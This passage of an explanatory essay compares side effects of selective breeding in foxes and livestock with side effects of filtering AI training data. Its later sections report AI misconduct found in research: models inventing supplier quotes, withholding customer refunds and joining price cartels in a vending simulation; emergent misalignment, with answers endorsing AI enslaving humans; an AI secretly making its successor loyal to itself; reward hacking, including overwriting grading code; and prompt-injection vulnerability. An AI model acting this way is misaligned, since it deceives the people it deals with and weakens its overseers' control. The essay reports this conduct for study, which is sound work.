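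| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Known in the Canadian foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unclear |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The Canadian history disproves the popular story that selection for tameness created these traits in wild foxes, but it does not rule out a correlated response, because selection can make an existing trait more common. White spots were 12 times as common in selected foxes as in unselected ones, and that difference still needs an explanation.

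Chance is one possible explanation, because only a small number of foxes founded each population, and in small populations gene variants can become common or disappear without any selection. Lord and colleagues also suggest that the breeders may have unconsciously favored foxes with the expected traits, since Belyaev was looking for them. If selection for tameness had caused the spots through a shared gene, the tamest foxes should have been the most likely to have spots, but nobody had reported such a link. In rats selected for tameness, genetic mapping showed that white spots and reduced fear were not inherited together.

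The evidence is somewhat better for the breeding season. According to an early report from the experiment, less fearful foxes bred earlier, and foxes that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. The unselected foxes also had higher levels of stress hormones, which can suppress reproduction in captivity. Reduced fear could therefore have lengthened the season directly. The practical gain was small because no pups from matings outside the normal season survived.

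The unselected foxes also did not represent wild foxes well. Kistner and colleagues compared 73 skulls from selected, unselected and wild foxes. The selected and unselected skulls differed slightly in average shape, but each farmed group differed almost three times as much from the wild foxes. The wild foxes' braincases had about 7 percent more volume relative to skull size. Whatever caused these differences affected both farmed groups, so selection for tameness in Siberia cannot explain them.

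Several researchers defended the domestication syndrome. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, argued that the evaluation by Lord and colleagues "comes up short". *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) argues that Lord and colleagues' criteria are too strict and that domestic animals do share a small core of traits, but agrees that there is little evidence that pleiotropy causes it. Lord and two of her coauthors replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many comparisons between domestic and wild animals are unsound. For example, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which are themselves descended from early domestic horses.

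The dispute has continued. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a similar experiment with rats to support the view that selection for tameness also changes other traits. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause. A better test would be to select several separate lines of foxes for tameness in the same way, because chance is unlikely to make white spots more common in every line.

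### Dairy fertility and selection indexes

Lower fertility in dairy cows is a clearer example of a side effect that breeders noticed and then reduced. The average American dairy cow gave about 2,400 kilograms of milk a year in 1950 and about 8,250 in 2000, because of changes in breeding and better feeding and management. Over much the same period, the share of first inseminations in New York herds that led to pregnancy fell from about 65 percent to about 40 percent. Changes in management contributed to this decline, but cows with genes for higher milk yield also tend to have genes for lower fertility.

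The heritability of fertility is only about 4 percent, so breeders had little reason to expect quick progress. But heritability can be low even when genetic differences are large, because feeding, disease and the timing of insemination can cause larger differences. With records from thousands of daughters, breeders can still identify bulls whose daughters conceive easily.

In 2003 the US Department of Agriculture added daughter pregnancy rate to Net Merit, its main index for ranking dairy bulls. This rate is the percentage of cows available for breeding that become pregnant in each 21-day period. The long genetic decline in Holstein fertility leveled off and later reversed, especially after DNA-based predictions came into use in 2009. Milk yield kept rising, to about 10,800 kilograms per cow in 2020. Some of the recovery in actual pregnancy rates came from hormone treatments that help farmers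 time insemination.

Cows can also lose fertility when breeders select for something other than milk. In the Aosta region of Italy, pairs of cows compete in traditional contests that end when one backs down, and breeders favor the winners. *Genetic correlations of direct and indirect genetic components of social dominance* (Tuliozi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 37,996 contests over 20 years and found that winning was genetically correlated with lower fertility, poorer udder health and more muscle around the neck and shoulders. Because every contest has a loser, selection cannot raise the average rate of winning, so breeders could see the side effects grow without any change in that average.

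An ordinary index like Net Merit weights each trait by its value, so fertility can still fall if the gain in other traits is worth more. A restricted index sets the weights so that the predicted genetic change in a chosen trait is zero.

The earlier example of calm but slow-growing cattle shows how this works. Both heritabilities were 0.25 and the genetic correlation was -0.5. If both traits have a standard deviation of 1, the genetic variance of growth is 0.25 and its genetic covariance with calmness is -0.125. A breeder who scores each animal as calmness plus b times growth will leave growth unchanged if:

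-0.125 + 0.25b = 0

The solution is b = 0.5. If the observed correlation is +0.25, as in the example with good feed, keeping the top 5 percent on this score raises calmness by 0.32 standard deviations. Selecting on calmness alone raises it by 0.52, so the breeder gives up nearly 40 percent of that progress to protect growth.

How well the index protects growth depends on how accurately the genetic correlation was estimated. If the true correlation were -0.7, the same index would lower growth by 0.08 standard deviations, which is still less than the 0.36 from selecting on calmness alone.

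When OpenAI reweighted the DALL·E 2 training images, it balanced only the data. The equivalent of a restricted index would require choosing weights that keep a behavior of the trained model constant.

Turkey breeders are at an earlier stage of this kind of correction. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) links an excessive emphasis on body weight and breast meat to poorer health, and recommends that breeders select more for leg health and less for growth.

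### Which programs get reported

A list of famous cases makes side effects look more common than they are. Researchers study infertile goats and dying pigs because these problems need explaining, while a program that goes well may appear only in a breeder's records. Suppose that 10 out of 100 programs cause serious harm, and that researchers publish reports on 8 of these 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Almost half of the published programs would then be failures, although the true rate is 10 percent.

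The scrapie research is less vulnerable to this problem because the concern was specific enough for other researchers to check. The finding that susceptible lambs survived better came from two flocks, and the much larger study did not confirm it. Without that study, the original finding might have become another standard example of a harmful side effect.

Unsuccessful programs can also be overlooked. Lord and colleagues mention that Belyaev also tried to breed tame river otters, but few reproduced in captivity and he stopped. That attempt produced no tame population to check for floppy ears or white spots, so accounts of selection for tameness rely heavily on the species that bred well.

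A breeding record with no reported problems does not prove that nothing else changed. Farmers notice dead lambs and infertile goats, but they may never measure a small change in behavior or in resistance to a rare disease. Planned selection experiments, such as those on rabbits and prawns, give a fairer estimate of how often side effects occur if the researchers choose which traits to measure in advance and publish the results whatever they find.

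## Abilities that change when flagged material is left out

Machine-learning researchers have run experiments on pretraining filters, testing the ability they wanted to remove as well as related and unrelated ones. The side effects of filtering out toxic language seem at first to contradict those of filtering out dangerous knowledge.

### Toxic text and the ability to recognize it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion weights each. For some, they removed C4 documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and compared each filtered model with one trained on all of C4. Before every test, they fine-tuned the models on examples of the task so that a model could not fail just because the task was new to it.

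Models trained with stricter filters wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxic text. This is a problem for websites that want a language model to moderate comments. The models that identified toxicity best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

The toxicity filters also affected how well the models answered questions that had nothing to do with toxicity. The table shows the percentage change from the unfiltered model for some of the question types:

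| Data removed | Wikipedia | Biomedical | Books | Common sense | Average of all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 2% | -1.0 | -0.5 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Most toxic 5% | -2.2 | -3.0 | -0.6 | +2.9 | -0.7 |
| Most toxic 14% | -2.1 | -2.9 | +0.1 | -0.9 | -1.2 |
| Most toxic 24% | -4.2 | -3.3 | -0.9 | -0.3 | -2.0 |
| Most toxic 39% | -3.8 | -2.5 | -1.4 | -1.3 | -2.7 |
| Least toxic 8% | +0.4 | +0.7 | +3.8 | +4.1 | +1.7 |

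Having less text to learn from may explain some of the models' lost ability, as Longpre and colleagues note, but it cannot explain all of it. In their study, removing the 27 percent of C4 with the lowest quality scores raised the average by 1.2 percent, while removing the most toxic 24 percent lowered it by 2.0 percent.

The toxic documents were probably more useful than the low-quality ones. In C4 they were about 2.5 times as long as the average document, and they tended to have higher quality scores than documents with little toxicity. Books help explain this, because a novel can be well written and still contain a lot of swearing and sex. A toxicity filter can therefore remove some good prose from the training data, in addition to the dialect and identity effects described earlier. Quality filters improved most abilities but made the models' output more toxic.

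### Toxic data and later correction

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining before they release it, so a filter's effect on that later training matters too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using Olmo-1B, which has about a billion weights. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, up to 25 percent of the data. They trained two models on each mixture.

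The models trained on more 4chan posts were better at detecting toxicity. Li and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to separate toxic from harmless text. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model with none. The difference was larger in the few parts of the network that best separated the two kinds of text.

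A smaller experiment suggests why. A network often has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap for a concept i as its entanglement:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1. If the entanglement is 0.8, pushing the network's activity one unit along one concept's direction also moves it 0.8 units along another's. In a network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples.

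Entanglement resembles a genetic correlation, and in this experiment it depended on how much data the network was trained on. A filter that makes toxic text rare might therefore increase the overlap between toxicity and other concepts, so that later attempts to suppress toxicity do more damage elsewhere.

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the trained models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction for toxicity while it writes. Another was DPO, a form of training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the toxicity of the models' responses to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

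| Correction | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every correction. Ordinary fine-tuning made little difference to either model, however, and strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88.

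Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan data gave lower loss (2.65) and lower toxicity (16.3) than strong steering of the model trained without it. On a second set of prompts, however, the strongly steered model without 4chan data was less toxic, at 13.3 compared with 20.1, so the advantage of the 4chan data depended partly on the test.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan and rose again beyond that, though Li and colleagues expect the best percentage to differ for other models. The 4chan models also trained on more text, because the researchers added posts without removing other text. Some of the benefit could come from the extra text or from the forum's slang rather than from its toxicity.

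### Filters against dangerous knowledge

Filters meant to remove knowledge have had smaller reported side effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models with 6.9 billion weights from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final part. The team repeated a little text for the filtered models so that they trained on the same amount as the unfiltered ones.

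The researchers measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent right, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second version of the test, where the model judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

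O'Brien and colleagues used tests of school and college biology to check for side effects on a neighboring subject. To check more distant abilities, they tested 53 other academic subjects, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday situations. They found only minor effects on general abilities and no apparent net loss outside biology, but they warn that removing so much text could change behavior that standard tests do not cover.

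The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. Much like the unfiltered model, they did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. The filter kept them from storing certain facts, but they could still read and reason about the subject.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples.

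At the chosen threshold, accuracy on questions about weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model's margin above chance shrank by a third. Scores for chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Math scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. When the filter was too strict, scores for ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

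This test could easily have missed a side effect, because the main effect was only 2.9 points. A loss one-fifth as large in chemistry and biology would be about 0.6 points. Each weapons score had an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so if the science test was about as precise, a 0.6-point loss would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Chen and colleagues also found that the model that did best at spotting harmful text in artificial test documents, a large prompted model, did not make the best filter. When they used it to double-check the documents their smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

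### Removing words instead of documents

Much of the text that a document filter discards is harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove only the harmful part. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the models' knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

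The document classifier flagged 18 percent of the pages, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. If flagged pages were about as long as the others, the non-medical text that the filter discarded made up around 9 percent of all the text. The filter also missed many pages with some medical content, because 77 percent of all pages contained at least one medical token. A page on hydroponic farming, for example, might mention *E. coli* in a single sentence.

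Rathi and Radford compared this filter with two ways of filtering single tokens:

- With masking, the model can read the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them.
- With removal, a blank placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Both resemble the engineered cotton that lacks its toxin only in the seed, because they leave the rest of the document in place.

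The researchers trained models with 521 million weights at many filter thresholds. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering always reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. They then gave multiple-choice questions to the models with 1.8 billion weights. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

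To express the size of the main effect, Rathi and Radford compared computing costs. They trained a filtered model, measured its loss on medical text, and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computing used by the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model would need

For the largest models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and token removal more than 7,000 times. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size, so an experiment on small models would have underestimated it.

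The models' written answers confirm that they had lost more than the ability to predict medical vocabulary. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model with document filtering correctly named contaminated food but listed the wrong bacteria.

In smaller models, starting the filter 40 percent of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the last part of the data may therefore see small side effects simply because the filter has little effect.

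Next, Rathi and Radford tested whether developers could still control a model's behavior on the removed subject. They fine-tuned each of the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then gave it new examples of both:

| Filter | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice as many as without a filter | No notable increase |
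| Token masking | Slightly fewer than without a filter | No notable increase |
| Document filter | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

A model trained on data with tokens removed was easier to teach to refuse requests than a model that had learned medicine. Filtering out whole documents made refusal harder to teach, and the resulting model could hardly distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

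### A hacking filter in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used a knowledge filter on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by November 4, which would let anyone download and alter it, and did not want to release a more capable hacking tool than those already available. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills.

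Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81 percent. The earlier model Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but undid only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points gained since K3.

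K3 is a poor baseline for judging the filter. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and received much more reinforcement learning. If so, the base may have learned about cyberattacks before Moonshot filtered the data, which would help explain the filter's modest effect. Ordinary coding practice may also teach much of what hacking requires, because a programmer who can find and fix a flaw knows a good deal about exploiting it.

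Coding is the ability most likely to suffer from a filter against hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On another Moonshot test, its share of false claims was 8.3 percent, down from 23.4 percent for K3. The blog also announces major advances in 3D modeling and financial research.

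The filtered model is clearly very good at coding, but we cannot tell from these scores whether filtering had side effects. We would need the unfiltered version's scores on the same tests, and Constantin gives its score only for hacking. If the unfiltered version solved 70 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks, for instance, filtering would have lowered the model's coding score by more than four points.

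### Recognizing toxicity and recognizing an unfamiliar subject

In the toxicity experiments, models trained on less flagged material were worse at recognizing it. But after token removal, a model that had learned almost no medicine was better than an unfiltered model at picking out health questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford argue that these results are compatible because the two tasks differ.

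Toxic sentences consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless ones. To recognize a veiled insult, a model has to learn how ordinary words combine into an insult, and a toxicity filter removes the examples that would teach it this. Medical questions, however, contain words such as "thrombus". If a filter removes text with these words, the model gets little or no training in predicting them. It can then learn to refuse whenever a question looks unfamiliar, without knowing what the words mean.

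If this explanation is right, a filtered model should distinguish medicine from other subjects but have trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes on the models' internal activity. The probes separated medical from other text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But in small models with token filtering, probes were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

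O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference similarly, suggesting that a model may need to see a tendency such as rudeness to avoid it, whereas a filter can keep out precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents. Text about AI misbehavior is harder to classify this way because it can convey both facts and a way of behaving.

The document filter's result is harder to explain, because its model also had little medical knowledge but was bad at refusing. One possible reason is that the filter left medical words scattered through the documents it kept. Medicine would then be only partly unfamiliar to the model, making unfamiliarity a less reliable signal for when to refuse.

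A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about a rare language or an obscure board game. The ordinary requests in Rathi and Radford's test came from a general collection, so the test probably included few such questions. If the filter had removed material on both flu symptoms and making viruses more dangerous, a developer also could not easily teach the model to discuss the first but refuse to help with the second.

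### Side effects and distance from the removed subject

If a language model's knowledge of closely related subjects is more strongly correlated, as some traits are in a herd, filtering out one subject should have smaller side effects on less related subjects. Results from the knowledge filters fit this pattern. Removing medicine slightly reduced knowledge of biology but not of less related subjects, and Anthropic's strictest filters did the most damage to knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

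In another test, Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile, a dataset made up of labeled sources, leaving out one source or group of sources at a time. Leaving out PubMed, a large collection of medical papers, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 percent, as expected. But it also lowered scores on common-sense questions by 5.9 percent, which seems to contradict the prediction.

The common-sense result may be partly an accident of the comparison. All nine of the models with something left out did worse on common-sense questions than the model trained on the full dataset, even the one that had lost only 1 percent of the data. If the full model happened to do unusually well on those questions, every removal would look harmful. Subtracting the average effect of the other eight removals corrects for this:

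| Type of question | Effect of removing PubMed | Average effect of the other eight removals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | -5.8 | -0.9 | -4.9 |
| Academic | -1.5 | +0.2 | -1.7 |
| Common sense | -5.9 | -4.7 | -1.2 |
| Web | -3.0 | -4.3 | +1.3 |
| Wikipedia | -0.3 | -1.8 | +1.5 |
| Books | +3.9 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Slightly altered questions | +3.9 | +0.8 | +3.1 |

*Effects are percentage changes from the model trained on the full dataset.*

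After this correction, scores fell most on biomedical questions and second most on academic questions, as the correlation account predicts, but only the biomedical result is convincing. The scores in the last two rows rose by more than the academic score fell, and there is no obvious reason why removing medical papers would improve those abilities, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

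Other removals did not follow the pattern. Leaving out academic papers, which made up 13 percent of the data, raised scores on academic questions by 2.2 percent, while leaving out the general web pages of Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9 percent. Longpre and colleagues think that web pages also cover many academic topics, so a model can learn them without the papers. The toxicity filters were another exception. They hurt answers about Wikipedia articles more than answers about books, even though the books in the Pile contain far more toxic language.

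A defender of the correlation account could reasonably reply that two abilities may depend on the same training text even if their subjects seem unrelated. But then a developer cannot predict side effects from how similar the subjects seem and has to measure the correlation directly. If researchers decide which abilities are closely related only after seeing which ones changed, the account can fit any result.

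When side effects shrink with distance from the filtered topic, the cause may be the classifier's mistakes rather than how the model learns. A classifier for medical text is more likely to remove a biology page by mistake than a page about contract law. Biology ability would then drop most simply because the model was trained on less biology. The token-filtering results suggest that this explains part of the damage, because the more precise filter did less harm to biology for the same loss of medical ability.

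Researchers could separate the two causes by training a third model on data that excludes the biology text the filter flagged by mistake but keeps the medical text. If this model were as bad at biology as the filtered one, the lost biology text would explain the side effect. If it did better, learning medicine must also help a model learn biology.

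## Conduct that changes when flagged material is left out

Leaving out training material can change a model's conduct as well as its abilities. The clearest example in a released model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). Anthropic had trained the previous version, Claude Opus 4.7, on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, which try to cheat or manipulate it. According to the Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic discovered that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

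### Honesty and profit in a simulated shop

The effect appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version of the test includes suppliers who try to cheat, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. Anthropic ran both models at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts:

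| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | -27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | -73% |

Opus 4.8 did not repeat the misconduct of Opus 4.7, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. A higher effort setting raised Opus 4.7's balance but roughly halved Opus 4.8's. Anthropic gives no margins of error, so chance may explain part of the difference between effort settings.

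Some of the lost profit may have been earned through dishonesty. In a multiplayer version of the shop, Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to negotiate lower prices, and it paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. A model that stops doing this will earn less even if it is just as skilled. But a model that falls for more scams has lost a useful skill, because being cheated does not make it more honest. A model can also profit without this kind of dishonesty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the multiplayer version while quoting real prices and refunding its customers, although it joined price cartels.

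Anthropic links only the shop results to the removal. Opus 4.8 was also more honest than Opus 4.7 about flawed code, but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. One commentator inferred that the missing training against adversarial agents caused the vulnerability. That is plausible, since scams and hidden instructions both rely on misplaced trust, but the two models differ in many other ways.

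The better conduct may also be fragile. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a blog post about the test, reports that the model refused unethical actions, apparently to avoid bad consequences. It rejected one price-fixing scheme as risky and probably against the rules, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics and integrity. If Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior, the model might behave worse where it expects no punishment.

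Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest. The next models still misbehaved in the shop. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5, tested in June, a step back toward the earlier, more deceptive models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces with competitors. These results do not show that Anthropic had restored the business training, because other changes to the models could have caused the misbehavior.

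### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one kind of misconduct can produce other kinds that the examples do not contain, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers said that AI should enslave humans.

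Betley and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what in the data mattered. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause misalignment. A second model was fine-tuned on code with the same flaws as the original insecure code, but the users in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. This model did not become misaligned either, and the assistant in its training examples was not deceiving anyone.

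A common explanation is that models learn during pretraining to write as many kinds of personas, from helpful experts to con men. An assistant that slips flaws into a customer's code resembles a malicious persona. Training on examples of that behavior strengthens the persona, which then affects answers on other subjects.

Studies of models' internal activity support this explanation. OpenAI researchers found a direction in that activity associated with morally dubious characters, and shifting the activity along it increased or reduced misalignment. Another group took a direction from one misaligned model and used it to reduce misalignment in models fine-tuned on other kinds of bad advice. Such a direction resembles a gene that affects several traits, because it influences several kinds of conduct.

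These experiments add bad examples to the training data rather than filtering them out. Removing the insecure code from the fine-tuning data would prevent the misalignment it causes, but it could not improve a model that already gives no misaligned answers. The effect may also depend on the code's source. Much of the insecure code on the web comes from programmers who made honest mistakes or teachers who point out the flaws. Such code is weak evidence of malice, so removing it from pretraining might not make a model more honest.

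### Text about misbehaving and well-behaved AI

Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or attack people, and a model might imitate these systems when it writes as an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing this text improves a model's conduct. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each.

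The researchers' filter removed any document that contained a term such as "large language model" or the name of a fictional evil AI, and any document that contained both a word such as "robot" and a negative word such as "kills". These documents made up 9.3 percent of the main pretraining text and 7.9 percent of a shorter final part. The researchers repeated other documents to replace them.

Tice and colleagues trained other models with extra AI-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the text. There were two sets of these documents, one in which AI systems behaved badly when facing high-stakes choices and one in which they behaved well. The researchers then asked every model 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI system designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.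 The extra documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions but not in the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios | Covered scenarios after later training | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 49% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 48% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 46% |
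| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 45% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 16% | 47% |

*Later training consisted of fine-tuning and DPO. The ability score is an average over seven tests taken after it.*

Before later training, the filter reduced misaligned choices in the covered scenarios by 14 percentage points, while adding text about well-behaved AI reduced them by 36. After later training, these reductions shrank to 4 and 22 points. Filtering lowered average ability by about one point, and adding the text lowered it by about four. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance.

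The unfiltered model's high rate of misaligned choices may be partly an artifact of the test. That model had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would make exactly 50 percent misaligned choices even if it had no preference for misconduct. Some of the filter's apparent benefit could therefore come from a weaker tendency to choose by position.

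Before further training, the filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered one for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy on a personality test. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random guessing. Further training removed most of the personality differences between the models.

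Text about badly behaved AI made the model worse at first, but after later training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the filtered one. This resembles the earlier finding that posts from the abusive forum 4chan made toxicity easier to correct. But when the researchers added the bad examples only in the last tenth or last hundredth of pretraining, the models still made misaligned choices 45 to 46 percent of the time after later training.

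The documents about well-behaved AI often describe a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A filter that looks for AI terms near negative words would remove many of them, along with the stories about evil robots. Adding these documents improved the models a lot, but some good examples may help less. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction with kind and loyal AI characters, the models improved much less. The stories were usually set in situations unlike those in the test, and much of the text described scenery and plot.

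The filter did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each of their main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the filtered model and the one trained on good examples. After fine-tuning on financial advice, the model trained on good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The filter may have failed because it removed stories about evil machines but left many examples of human villains that a model could imitate.

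A filter that selects documents by subject can also remove documents with opposite effects on conduct. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on two sets of fictional documents about reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. One set described Claude as a model that often does this, and the other described it as a model that never does. Both sets used keywords related to reward hacking about equally often, and neither contained demonstrations of it.

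Training a Claude Haiku model on the documents about a cheating Claude raised its reward hacking from 4.1 to 7.2 percent, while training on the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 2.9 percent. A keyword filter would probably remove both sets. The documents about a cheating Claude also increased deception and made the model more likely to agree with a user's political views. The documents about an honest Claude made it less likely to agree with those views but did not affect deception.

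Hu and colleagues found that realistic later training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the code that grades an answer, but that some of the influence could remain hidden. In a further experiment, they trained models to be helpful, after which the models showed little sign of reward-seeking. They then used reinforcement learning that encouraged cheating. The models that had earlier trained on documents about a cheating Claude then reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others.

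### Broad and narrow traits in fine-tuning data

Removing individual words worked well for medical knowledge in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but conduct is often harder to locate in a text. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tested this by planting five traits in a model's training data: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each trait, they altered 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples and 5 percent of the DPO answer pairs. The model trained to mention goblins did so in half its answers on one set of tests.

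The researchers tried four ways of preventing the model from learning each trait:

- **Token filtering** leaves out the individual tokens that express the trait.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait. Developers drop the instruction when they test or release the model.
- **Activation steering** shifts the model's internal activity toward the trait during training, so that its weights do not have to change to produce it.
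- **Reward shaping** subtracts a penalty for the trait from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggested.

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect as the security-class comparison in the emergent misalignment experiment. If the training prompt asks for bad behavior, the model can learn to behave badly only on request. A cattle breeder similarly adjusts an animal's weight for rich feed before judging its genes. Both methods attribute part of the trait to the surroundings.

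All four methods could reduce the planted traits, but token filtering was less reliable for broad ones. It can remove a specific word such as "goblin", but formality and overconfidence are spread across word choice, sentence structure and what an answer leaves out, so removing a few formal words leaves the rest of a formal answer in the data. Removing whole answers would have worked perfectly in this experiment because Bhalla and colleagues knew which ones they had altered, but developers usually have to rely on a classifier to find answers with unwanted traits.

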